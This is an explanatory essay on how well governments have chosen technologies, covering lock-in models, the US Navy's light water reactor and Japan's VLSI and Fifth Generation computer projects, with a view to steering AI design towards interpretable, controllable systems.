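# Industrial policy's record at picking technologies, and what it implies for steering AI design

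## What does it mean for a government to pick a technology?

Industrial policy is deliberate government action to change which industries or technologies an economy develops. Governments practise it when they subsidise battery factories, shield shipyards from foreign rivals or pay for research on one kind of computer. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2023) identifies choice as the defining feature of such policy. Officials promote some activities over others, though they seldom mention the ones they pass over. The definition excludes interest rates and other measures that act on the whole economy.

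Governments practised industrial policy long before the term existed. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton asked the US Congress to subsidise the new country's manufacturers. *Endless Industrial Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Congress declined the subsidies but adopted most of his proposed tariffs. For computing, the main evidence comes from four places. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) guided the country's industries after the Second World War and in the early 1980s organised the Fifth Generation Computer programme, a national effort to build a new kind of computer. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research that might serve the military. The European Union's framework programmes, which began in 1984, are multi-year budgets for research, much of it by teams from several countries. China's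 five-year plans, and sector plans such as Made in China 2025, list the industries and technologies its government wants to advance.

### Rate, direction and profit

Governments can change how fast a technology advances, in which direction it advances, and which country or firm profits. A tax credit for all research mostly affects speed, because each firm still decides what to study. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) illustrates direction with the work of the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, which opened the way both to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly raised crop yields, and to the mass production of more powerful explosives. More money for chemistry would not have determined which of the two the world got more of.

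Politicians often care most about who profits. Some early standards for electrical voltage and frequency served to make imported equipment more expensive. Japan's vehicle inspections were so strict that owners had to replace cars only a few years old, which raised the sales and profits of Japanese carmakers.

Official documents often combine these aims. The OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly rich countries, called for larger investment in research and for greater "directionality" in the same sentence. The OECD's *Mobilising science, technology and innovation policies for transformative change* adds competitiveness and technological sovereignty, which concern who profits and who depends on whom. Strictly speaking, picking a technology means changing direction. A country can double its chip output, or take half the market from a rival, without picking a technology if it uses the same design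 as everyone else.

### Technical paths and paradigms

A technical path is the line of designs that a field improves step by step. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Dosi (1982) called this line a trajectory and the shared outlook behind it a paradigm, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists work. According to Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, a paradigm contains a view of which problems matter and what users need, a body of scientific principles and working methods, and criteria for judging whether one design is better than another.

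*Innovation policy* (Edler and Fagerberg, 2017) points out that electric cars were as common as petrol cars more than a century ago. Engineers and firms then concentrated on petrol, the cars got better, and supporting infrastructure grew up around them. A petrol engine that burns 10 per cent less fuel is a step along that path, while a battery car belongs to another path, with its own problems of range and charging. The petrol car's long hold on the market is an example of lock-in, where a design stays dominant because people have invested so much in it, whether or not it is the best.

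When a technological paradigm changes, the measures of progress change too. Engineers who worked on thermionic valves, the glass tubes of early electronics, worried about heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. Dosi and Nelson note that when solid-state components replaced valves, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation mattered far more. A new technology may therefore look worse than it is if people judge it only by the old measures. Even when a technology is developing along a steady path, engineers may agree on where their field is heading and still misjudge the time and money it will take to get there.

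### Naming the design or naming the result

A policy is technology-specific if its support or rules specify the design to be used, and technology-neutral if they specify only the desired result. A subsidy for wind turbines is technology-specific. *Green Industrial Policy and Technology Neutrality* (Aisbett, Cheng and Beck, 2021) describes a price on carbon emissions as the classic neutral measure. The polluter pays for each tonne and decides whether to build turbines, capture the carbon or burn less fuel. The economic reasoning is that emissions cause the harm, so the government should target them and leave the engineering to others. Dominique Foray, an economist of innovation, describes neutral support of this kind as the usual practice of the past thirty years.

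The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest, because officials who specify a result can still favour a design without naming it. Australia's national hydrogen strategy, the test case in *Should Green Industrial Policy Be Technology Neutral?* (Aisbett, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), supports "clean" hydrogen, which it defines as hydrogen from renewable energy, or from fossil fuels with "substantial" carbon capture. That wording admits coal and gas on a condition nobody has quantified, and it excludes hydrogen made from water with nuclear power. Aisbett and colleagues found the weight of argument and evidence strongly against making neutrality a formal rule in green industrial policy. Azar and Sandén (2011), in *The elusive quest for technology-neutral policies*, had concluded that neutrality cannot and should not be the main guide for climate policy. Both works concern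 energy, where governments can at least measure carbon in tonnes. It is harder to measure whether an AI system is "understandable" or "controllable", so the wording matters more.

Edler and Fagerberg list fifteen instruments of innovation policy, some of which act on the supply of new technology and some on the demand for it. Eight kinds of instrument bear on the design of computers and AI:

- Grants pay researchers or firms for projects that officials or expert panels select, sometimes with a common evaluation, meaning a shared task, dataset and score on which the funder compares all its teams.
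- State laboratories employ the researchers directly, so that the government sets their agenda.
- Consortia bring several firms, often competitors, into one research project and split the cost.
- Purchasing gives a design its first large customer, and a government can also order a product that nobody yet sells.
- Standards fix a common specification, so that different firms' products work together or meet the same test.
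- Performance rules set a result that every product must reach, as US car regulation did when it pushed manufacturers towards air bags and catalytic converters.
- Prizes pay whoever reaches a stated goal, and pay nothing for failed attempts.
- Access to computers gives researchers machine time they could not otherwise afford, which the government can offer to everyone or reserve for one line of work.

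### Four questions for every case

Governments' own announcements are a poor guide to whether a choice worked. Four questions give a fairer test, and they apply equally to a Japanese computer project and a European research programme:

1. Did the field move?
2. Did it move because of the state?
3. Was the chosen path a good one in hindsight?
4. What did it cost, including the paths neglected?

Juhász and colleagues distinguish between a policy that is effective and one that succeeds. If a government sets out to expand steelmaking and does so, its policy is effective, but it doesn't succeed if the market failure that needed correcting was in pharmaceuticals. Proof that the state changed a field therefore doesn't show that the change was worth making.

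Whether a technology looks like a good choice depends on when it is judged. Petrol cars were perhaps a sensible choice given what people knew a century ago, but their greenhouse gas emissions now make them look like a worse one. Acemoglu adds a difficulty that bears directly on AI. An economist can estimate the damage from pollution and correct for it without guessing which technology will win. It is much harder to show that an untried paradigm would have done better, or that researchers' enthusiasm for the current one is a fad.

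Money and talented people who go to one design are unavailable to others, and budgets don't show that loss. Markets also neglect alternatives. Acemoglu found in earlier work that they often spread research over too few, which leaves an economy exposed when conditions change. By that argument, a public programme can be worth its cost even if its design loses, provided it kept open an option that companies had dropped. The same argument counts against a state pushing everyone towards a single design.

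### What would have happened anyway

The hardest of these questions is whether the state caused the change, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. Officials do not choose industries at random, so the industries they supported differed from the others from the start, and comparing the two groups does not by itself show the policy's effect.

Juhász and colleagues show how badly this can mislead with a small model. Let θ stand for the handicap an industry suffers from a market failure, such as knowledge that leaks to competitors before the inventor can earn from it, and let s be the subsidy. The industry's growth is

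g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s),

where A is growth without any handicap and φα(s) is the cost of running the subsidy. Because that cost rises ever more steeply, even a wise government stops short of removing the whole handicap. The industries with the worst handicaps then receive the largest subsidies and still grow the slowest. A government that hands money to its friends produces the same pattern, since larger favours mean more waste and less growth. A researcher who sees only subsidies and growth cannot tell these governments apart, although abolishing the wise one's subsidies would leave its economy worse off.

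Timing can also mislead, because governments often endorse what is already under way. China now accounts for about half of the world's e-commerce sales, and *Industrial Policy Under Uncertainty* (Ang 2026) traces the central government's part in that growth. The first relevant directive, in 2000, covered little more than online information and web design for a fee. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved experimental zones for cross-border e-commerce at the request of Zhejiang province, after the industry had proved viable. The state helped the industry spread, but central planners had not foreseen it, so an account that began in 2015 would wrongly credit them with picking it.

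Historians can still narrow the range of plausible answers by checking what researchers were doing before the money arrived, whether the field moved the same way in countries without the programme, and whether people stayed on the path once support ended. Edler and Fagerberg summarise a survey of more than 700 studies and evaluations, which found that innovation policies mostly had the immediate effects their designers expected, but that their wider effects were far less certain.

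Famous cases also bias the debate. Supporters of industrial policy point to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China, while opponents point to the Concorde airliner and Malaysia's Proton car. Each side can explain away the other's examples, more easily when the definition of industrial policy is loose. *Questioning Industrial Policy*, from the Cato Institute, a US think tank sceptical of intervention, complains that advocates can disown failures as not really industrial policy and claim loosely related successes. Whether DARPA counts also depends on the definition. Issues in Science and Technology argues that its work was not industrial policy, because the benefits to the civilian economy were incidental to a military mission. Juhász and colleagues use a wider definition that includes the public research of the space race. The wider definition is more useful for studying the direction of technology,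 because military budgets can redirect a field as surely as civilian ones.

A single win or loss is also weak evidence about the officials who backed it. The US Department of Energy guaranteed a loan to Solyndra, a solar cell maker that failed, and gave similar help to Tesla, which became a giant. Juhász and colleagues argue that a government that never backed a failure would be taking too little risk, and that the better test is whether it can withdraw support from failing projects. Solyndra still counts against the department by that test, because the department kept supporting the company long after its prospects had gone.

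### The AI terms

An AI paradigm is a broad approach to building AI, with its own methods, tools and measures of progress. Symbolic AI applies logical inference to explicit, readable rules. A bank's symbolic program might contain the rule that an applicant without income gets no loan, and anyone who reads the program can find that rule. A neural network is a system of many adjustable numbers that learns from data rather than following written rules. The bank's developers would train it on past loans, adjusting the numbers until its predictions fit, and no single number would explain a decision. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained mainly to predict text. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. For example, a bank might use a network to read the loan application and written rules to decide on it. An architecture is the structure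 of one kind of system within a paradigm, much as the diesel engine is one design among engines that burn fuel.

An AI system is interpretable by design if its builders designed it so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. After-the-fact interpretability is the attempt to explain a system that nobody built to be understood, for example by tracing which of a network's internal numbers change when the text mentions a certain city. A system is controllable if the people responsible for it can reliably direct, correct and stop it. Understanding and control often help each other, but a system can have one without the other. A driver can stop a car without knowing how the engine works, and someone who has read every line of a program may have no way to switch it off.

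Economists already discuss steering AI, mainly for the benefit of workers. Acemoglu suggests that many researchers prize algorithms that match human performance, and that this draws effort towards automation and away from tools that complement people. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) calculate in *Steering Technological Progress* that steering brings larger benefits where social safety nets work less well. Steering AI to make it easier to interpret or control has a different goal but would have to use much the same instruments.

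A government steering AI design would also start with an established design already in place. Today's strongest AI systems are built on LLMs, and private companies build most of them. A rival design may need more computation to reach the same performance, and the multiple is called its compute penalty. If the penalty were ten, a government that favoured the rival would have to pay for the extra computation, require companies to pay for it, or fund research to try to reduce the penalty.

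## Why might a field settle on a worse design, and when could public support move it?

A field can start to lock in a design long before that design is proven. Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience, suppliers set up, and users can share parts and skills. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. An early lead can then grow until almost nobody chooses the alternative, even if it would have turned out better with the same amount of work. Public support can sometimes change the outcome, and its cost depends on how early it starts and whether the alternative can do the same jobs.

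### How one design takes a market

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagined two new designs, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. He published a version of the model in 1989 that has been cited over 13,000 times, according to the social scientist Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

Users arrive one at a time in random order. Each must choose a design on arrival, keeps it for good, and considers only what the two designs are worth at that moment. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B. For a user who prefers B, the designs are worth

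A: a + s·n_A

B: b + s·n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each design, s is the value of one more adopter, and b is larger than a. This user switches to A when A's lead outweighs the original preference:

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

Suppose B starts with an advantage of 5 for these users and each adopter adds 0.5. They switch to A once its lead exceeds 5 / 0.5 = 10 adopters. Users who prefer A will also switch if B gets far enough ahead. Until then, both groups choose the design they prefer, and the lead rises and falls at random. Once A is more than 10 ahead, everyone chooses A and each new adopter widens the gap.

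One design must eventually take the whole market, but nobody can tell in advance which, because the outcome depends partly on the order in which users happen to arrive. If the two groups' preferences are equally strong, each design has an even chance of winning, and with the numbers above it takes about 120 users on average to settle the contest. If A's supporters are twice as attached to their design as B's are to theirs, A wins about two times in three.

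Some technologies instead become less attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Users then turn back to the alternatives, several technologies share the market, and the effects of early chance events average out. Arthur also allows that two designs can coexist if the benefits of experience level off.

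In another of Arthur's examples, the plainly worse design wins. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reprint the example in *Path Dependence* in order to dispute it. Design A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adopters. Design B is worth 4 to its first user and gains 3 with every ten. The first user takes A, and so does everyone else. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with the same number of adopters.

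### The price of waiting

With the first set of numbers, when A is 30 adopters ahead, that lead is worth 15 to a user who prefers B, while the user's original preference for B is worth 5. The government must therefore pay that user 10 to stay with B.

It must also keep paying. Users who prefer A still choose A, so the lead stays at about 30 and the next B supporter needs the same 10. To make B self-supporting, the government has to win over A's supporters too, and the first of them costs 20. Each success lowers the price by 0.5, until B is 10 ahead and needs no more help. If the government pays every arriving user the same amount, and both groups' preferences are equally strong, the costs are roughly as follows:

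| A's lead when support starts | Payment to keep one B supporter on B | Total cost of moving the market to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10 | 0 | 105 |
| 30 | 10 | 410 |
| 50 | 20 | 915 |

A delay that takes the lead from 10 to 30 nearly quadruples the total. The real ratio would depend on the technology, but the model implies that waiting makes a change of path more expensive and that, beyond some point, a modest subsidy achieves nothing.

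Arthur likewise concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the start, when a small push can decide which design wins. Keeping two designs in balance later is much harder. If roads have pulled ahead of railways, for example, a small subsidy won't restore the railways, and a large one may drive out the roads.

### Do markets correct such mistakes?

Arthur assumes that users cannot wait, make agreements or look ahead, and that nobody owns either design. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that these assumptions produce his result. If a company owned design B in the second example, it could pay the first ten users 6 each and the next ten 3 each, a total of 90. B would then match A's starting value and need no further help. If the values rise in steps of ten users, a hundred users would get a total of 1,750 from B and 1,450 from A, so the owner could recover the 90 through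 later prices. Buyers who expected B to become popular might choose it even without payment.

Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* also separates three claims that people often confuse. An early choice may be hard to reverse but still good. It may look bad later, although nobody could have known at the time. Or it may have been an avoidable mistake, because someone knew of a better option and a feasible way to reach it. Only an avoidable mistake shows that the market failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing example of one in a private market.

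Their best evidence comes from the examples that others had used to show lock-in. In home video, buyers abandoned the early leader, Sony's Betamax, for VHS, a format that suited them better, although popular accounts held that Betamax was superior. Betamax went on sale in 1975, two years before the American company RCA began selling VHS machines. The main difference was that VHS tapes ran for longer. RCA's machine recorded for four hours, enough for a football game. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax had only 12 per cent of the world market.

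The standard typewriter keyboard, QWERTY, is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Arthur described it as manifestly inefficient and mentioned reports that August Dvorak's rival layout was 35 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most such claims to Dvorak's own writings. Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, also supervised a US Navy study that favoured his layout. Several other studies found that it had little or no advantage.

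These corrections show that lock-in to a bad design is less common than its early theorists implied, but not that it is rare everywhere. Liebowitz and Margolis limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known about choices made elsewhere. Even in private markets, an owner can earn back a subsidy only from benefits that customers will pay for. The owner of a design that is safer for bystanders cannot charge them for that safety, so the design may lose even in a market that works as Liebowitz and Margolis describe.

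Ownership can be a problem too. A company can own a video format more easily than a broad way of building engines or computers. Arthur points out that narrow patents are easy to get around, while a patent on a whole approach would stop others from exploring it.

The history of railway gauges supports a middle position. *Path Dependence*, an entry in the EH.net encyclopedia of economic history, says that new lines adopted their neighbours' track gauge even when their engineers preferred another. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of gauges, which found that railway promoters lacked perfect foresight but understood this effect and tried to lock in the gauge they favoured. It remains an open question whether they ended up with an efficient gauge.

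### Why researchers follow the leader

Arthur's model concerns people who choose between existing designs. Researchers decide which designs will improve, and Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled that choice for "clean" and "dirty" technologies. In each period scientists choose which of the two to work on. The average quality of technology j, written A_j, then grows according to

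A_j (now) = (1 + γ·η_j·s_j) × A_j (before)

where s_j is the share of scientists working on it, η_j is the chance that a project succeeds, and γ is the size of the improvement.

Scientists work on the technology where an invention will earn the most. A larger market attracts them because a better machine finds more buyers. A higher price for a technology's output also attracts them, which can favour the less developed technology because its output is scarce. Scientists also build on earlier inventions, so the same percentage improvement adds more to an advanced technology than to a backward one. When a clean and a dirty technology can easily replace each other, market size and the existing lead outweigh the effect of price. Research then goes to the dirty technology because it is already ahead, which extends its lead.

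Here too, the longer the switch is delayed, the longer the clean technology takes to catch up. Suppose a technology improves by 2 per cent a year when all scientists work on it, and the dirty technology starts out twice as good as the clean one. If all scientists move to clean research at once, the clean technology catches up after about 35 years. If they first spend another ten years on dirty research, it catches up about 45 years after they switch.

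How long the subsidy must last depends on how easily buyers can substitute one technology for the other. If companies can store and transport renewable electricity cheaply, it does nearly the same job as electricity from coal. Once it is good enough, buyers switch to it, its market grows and scientists work on it without further payment, so the subsidy can be temporary. If the technologies are weaker substitutes, buyers keep using a good deal of the dirty one however much the clean one improves. Acemoglu and colleagues found that preventing environmental disaster then requires permanent intervention. If the economy needs the two technologies together, only an end to growth prevents disaster in their model.

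The same distinction matters for AI. If a more interpretable design could do everything an LLM does, public support could end once the design matched LLMs' performance without needing more compute. If the design suited only some tasks, companies would keep using LLMs for the rest, and much of the research would still focus on LLMs.

Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend using a carbon tax to deal with today's emissions and research subsidies to redirect research, because a tax heavy enough to do both would distort the economy too much. Studies of actual inventions support the theory's claim that innovation responds to incentives. When energy prices were stable, manufacturers worked on making air conditioners cheaper, and after oil prices rose they worked on making them more efficient. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review of the field, reports ample evidence for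 this claim. It is harder to test whether research would stay on a new path after a subsidy ended.

### Quick wins and neglected alternatives

Competition can misdirect research even when no design is far ahead. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, show that firms race towards easy but less valuable inventions for fear that a rival will get there first. Firms also favour difficult projects from which they can keep a larger share of the benefit, which may not be the projects society values most. A policy can correct these errors only if it takes into account inventions that firms could have made but did not, and patents and prizes reward only the inventions that appear. An earlier summary of the paper, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), adds that such policies may leave society worse off than no policy.

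Subsidies that treat all research alike can also make matters worse. Suppose two firms can each work on an easy invention worth 10 or a harder one worth 12. The inventor of the easy one keeps all 10, but the inventor of the harder one keeps only 4 because others copy it. If both firms race for the easy invention, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 5, which is more than the 4 it would get from the harder one. Society then gets one invention worth 10, when it could have had both, worth 22.

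Now suppose a charity pays 1.5 to a firm that takes on the harder project. This raises the project's value to the firm to 5.5, so one of the two firms switches to it and society gets both inventions. If the government then doubles what firms earn from any invention, a place in the race is worth 10 and the harder project only 9.5, so the firm goes back to the race. The government has favoured neither invention, but its support has made the charity's payment too small to change the firm's choice.

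Researchers can crowd into the same line of research even when each chooses sensibly. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) attributes this to newcomers ignoring how their entry lowers everyone else's chance of a reward there. Too many researchers then enter "hot" lines, which may offer only small, easy improvements, while more valuable inventions are less likely to succeed.

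In such cases a government has to say which results it wants. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, found that drug companies' research early in the COVID-19 pandemic tilted away from vaccines. To correct this, they suggest subsidizing targeted research, letting competitors do research together, and committing to buy a successful product at a price based on its value before it is invented.

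Some alternatives have little value today but may become important when conditions change. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) explains that companies neglect them because, by the time people need such a technology, someone has usually improved on the first invention, so the original inventor earns little. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that demand arrives and a 30 per cent chance that someone invents a better version. Demand then arrives first only about one time in four. Society still gains from the early work, because the later inventor built on it.

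Kortum (2012), commenting on the paper, applied the argument to electric cars, which had no mass market at the time, so improving them would not bring in much profit. Acemoglu concludes that a planner concerned with the whole economy would spread research more widely and achieve faster growth. Researchers with unusual interests partly make up for the market's neglect, because some of them work on unfashionable designs whatever the pay. This helps less if a field's researchers become more alike, and by some measures AI research has narrowed.

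### What officials cannot know

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic objection to steering in 1945, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns local circumstances that no central office could collect. Prices let people act on that knowledge without anyone gathering it. Competition also reveals which products work, so an official who chooses in advance lacks the information it would have produced.

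This objection is strongest while two designs are level, when a small push is enough but nobody knows much about how either will develop. Bryan and Lemus's result adds to the difficulty, because a well-aimed policy needs information about inventions that do not yet exist.

Prices, however, reflect only the information that people have a reason to act on. If polluters don't pay for their pollution, the price of coal reflects little of the harm it does. A follower of Hayek could reply that a technology-neutral tax would correct the price, but that tax works less well where the harm is a rare accident or depends on properties nobody can yet measure.

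Officials can also pay for experiments without knowing which design will win. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology improves it and also shows how good it is. Private users have little reason to pay for what others will learn, so they may settle on a design too early. A planner who took that learning into account would run more trials. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the model describes a market failure that could in principle be remedied.

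Arthur warned that exploring many unknown paths is expensive, and that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to judge. His example in 1983 was the controversy over subsidies for solar energy, which has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against backing one design than against keeping several in development until there is evidence to compare them.

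### The navy's reactor

A state's choice shaped the whole field of civilian nuclear power, a history Cowan recounts in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). A reactor needs a coolant to carry away its heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that the reaction continues. Light water reactors use ordinary water for both. Competing designs in the 1950s included heavy water reactors, whose water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and gas-cooled reactors that used graphite as the moderator.

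The US Navy wanted a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and light water allowed a compact one. Its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. The same programme then led construction of the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the country's first large civilian nuclear plant, which started up in 1957. When electricity companies began ordering many reactors in the 1960s, American manufacturers already had years of experience with light water. They offered early plants at fixed prices that proved to be below cost, much as an owner in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument would pay early adopters. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water at the end of the decade. Most of the world's power reactors now use light water.

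There is strong evidence that the state moved the field. The navy paid to develop the design before a civilian market existed, for reasons that had little to do with cheap electricity. But a determined government could still keep another design in use. Canada stayed with heavy water, and Britain went on building gas-cooled reactors for decades.

The evidence that another design would have been better is much weaker, because nobody built the rival designs in comparable numbers. Cowan wrote that light water was considered inferior to other technologies, and the engineering arguments are plausible. For example, a large mass of graphite heats up slowly, which gives operators more time to respond if the coolant fails. But Britain's later gas-cooled reactors had long delays and large cost overruns. Experience with a few reactors, good or bad, does not show how a design would have performed with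 more development or with hundreds of reactors built.

*Path dependence* (2011), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, accepts that there is a reasonable case for lock-in here but says it still has to pass Liebowitz and Margolis's tests. Liebowitz and Margolis regard such claims as impossible to prove or refute, because the claims depend on what engineers would have learned from work they never did.

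We therefore don't know how much was lost by neglecting the other designs, but how the choice came about is clear enough. The first large customer needed a reactor small enough for a submarine, and the same design was then used in power stations on land, which didn't need a reactor that small.

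## What did Japan's MITI achieve when it chose a computing path?

Unlike the US Navy, which shaped civilian nuclear power without meaning to, Japan's MITI deliberately tried to shape computing, twice within a few years. From 1976 to 1980, its very large-scale integration (VLSI) project helped companies make denser chips of a kind that American firms were already developing. From 1982 to 1992, its Fifth Generation project funded a computer designed to reason in logic, an approach nobody had yet shown to be useful. The VLSI project became a standard example of MITI's success and the Fifth Generation project a standard example of its failure, but the evidence on both is more mixed.

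### Catching up with IBM

In 1975 a senior member of NTT, Japan's telephone company, visited IBM and saw what he took to be a chip that could store a million bits. *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (Fransman 2009) treats that visit as the immediate cause of the VLSI project. Japanese companies were only starting to produce memory chips that held about a thousand bits, according to *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* (Shimura 2016). But Fransman says Japan had already narrowed the technology gap considerably by 1976.

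Kiyonori Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983) reconstructs the project from interviews and internal records. Politicians in the ruling party came up with the idea of a joint laboratory. MITI doubted it would work, and the companies disliked it but wanted the money. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba eventually took part. The project spent about 70 billion yen, including 30 billion in interest-free government loans. About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five rivals, worked together in a wing of NEC's research centre.

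Yasuo Tarui, who ran the laboratory, later attributed its success partly to its choice of problems. It worked on problems that all five companies shared, such as drawing finer circuits and growing better silicon crystals, and left out design work close to products, as the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan recounts in *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

The project did have to choose between techniques for printing circuits. Chip makers print them by shining light through a patterned mask, but in the mid-1970s many engineers expected circuits to become too fine for light to print. The official research plan therefore called for electron beams and X-rays. The laboratory built several electron-beam machines, which proved useful for making masks. But engineers kept improving the optical method, and Sigurdson (2004) notes in *VLSI Revisited* that the expected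 switch to electron beams in the 1980s never came.

The project had also paid for work on an optical machine, the stepper, which prints one small area of the silicon at a time, although its planners expected the optical technique to fail. *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*, another of the museum's essays, reports that Nikon's Shoichiro Yoshida, who was in charge of the prototype and later became the company's president, credited the project with Nikon's success in the world market. An American company, GCA, had held about 90 per cent of that market until the early 1980s. The project arguably gained more from the stepper than from the technique its planners favoured.

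Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988, according to METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI. The state's contribution to that rise is harder to establish. METI estimates that subsidies to the five companies between 1973 and 1984 were at most 0.5 per cent of their sales. But these huge companies also sold turbines and televisions, and by Sakakibara's account the project's yearly budget was two or three times what they could otherwise have spent on chip research. Sigurdson also credits the companies' quality control and their ability to pay for new factories with money from their other businesses. The project probably sped up a rise that had already begun.

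Denser memory chips were a good choice for about a decade. But Sigurdson reports that some company insiders argued the project had mainly helped equipment makers, and that its concentration on memory had led Japan to neglect microprocessors and software. American companies, beaten in memory, moved into the chips that personal computers needed, while Korean and Taiwanese companies took over much of the memory business. Since Japan made the same kind of chip as everyone else, the project affected profits and the pace of chip development far more than the direction of computing.

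### Why MITI chose logic

By the end of the 1970s Japanese companies had nearly caught up, and MITI wanted a project that would contribute something original. Koichi Furukawa, who helped lead the research that followed, described the planning in an official summary, which Kahaner (1993) relayed in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. A committee met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 and considered five options, none of which was a machine that would learn from data: computers for logical inference, machines for large databases, powerful workstations, networks of specialised computers, and supercomputers for science.

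The committee settled on inference, with a logic programming language as the link between hardware and software. A logic program consists of facts and rules, rather than the step-by-step instructions used in most languages. For example, it might contain the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To answer the question "Who is Yumi's grandparent?", the computer finds the rule, looks up Yumi's parent, then Ken's parent, and returns "Aiko". Each match between a question and a rule or fact counts roughly as one logical inference.

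*Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 1984) describes the appeal of this approach. The same language could be used for AI, for databases and for specifying what software should do. It also seemed well suited to computers with many processors, because different processors might check a rule's conditions at the same time. MITI's planners hoped this would let them move away from the standard computer design, which carries out instructions one after another.

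This was symbolic AI, which uses rules that people can read. The project remains one of the largest investments any government has made in a readable form of AI, though MITI did not choose it for that reason. The choice was respectable at the time, because many AI researchers expected progress to come from expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

### The inference machines

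MITI and the computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982. The companies lent it researchers, and MITI paid the research budget. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Kahaner gives the plan and approximate budget for each stage:

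| Stage | Financial years | Budget (billion yen) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | 8 | Develop the basic technology |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | 22 | Build small and medium-sized subsystems |
| Final | 1989–92 | 24.6 | Build and evaluate a complete prototype |

ICOT first built the PSI, a workstation that ran one inference at a time. Its processor had built-in operations for the matching and searching that logic programs do constantly, and its operating system was written in a version of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. Researchers used the PSI to develop the rest of the project.

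The move to many processors exposed a problem with Prolog. When several rules could apply, Prolog tries the first and, if that fails, goes back and tries the next. This is easy on one processor, but when hundreds are working on connected parts of a problem and one reverses an earlier choice, the others may have to undo work that depended on it.

ICOT responded with a new language, KL1, based on a design by Kazunori Ueda. Each rule in KL1 begins with a test, and once a rule passes, the computer commits to it and drops the alternatives. A part of the program that needs a result from another part waits for it. This made parallel work manageable, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search through alternatives and had to write their own when they needed one. Furukawa called Ueda's design the project's most important achievement.

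The final machines, called PIMs, ran KL1 on many processors at once. The largest had 512 processors and another had 256. In ICOT's best-known test, a program that proved mathematical theorems ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. That is 86 per cent of the ideal speed-up, which was impressive for the time. But the single processor was also ICOT's own design, so the test showed that the work could be divided efficiently but didn't show that the machine was better than one a customer could buy.

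The original target was a prototype with about 1,000 processors, capable of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. ICOT built about 1,000 processors but spread them over several machines, as its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* shows. Furukawa forecast that by 2000 a single circuit board would make about 20 million inferences per second, 100 times as many as a PIM board. That implies about 200,000 per second for each PIM processor and about 100 million for the 512-processor machine, which is the bottom of the target range. Furukawa expected a machine the size of a large cabinet to reach a billion only later.

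### What the evaluators found

MITI invited foreign experts to a conference in June 1992 to judge the results, and most admired the science. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project "an outstanding success" that had shown logic to be an efficient basis for designing hardware and software together. Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, had shared the vision behind the project since 1979 and judged it by scientific criteria. Bibel conceded that it would count as a total failure so far by economic criteria, though its long-term impact might be enormous.

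Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, concluded that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but that its applications showed only that the approach was practical, not its "conclusive superiority". ICOT had written those applications as demonstrations, and Shapiro thought that people who needed such programs should have developed them. Most speakers at the evaluation workshop thought the hardware less important than the software, and some called the spending on hardware a mistake. These criticisms are more telling because they came from insiders. Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had lined up at the workshop to persuade MITI officials to extend ICOT's life, and had himself designed one of the languages that influenced KL1.

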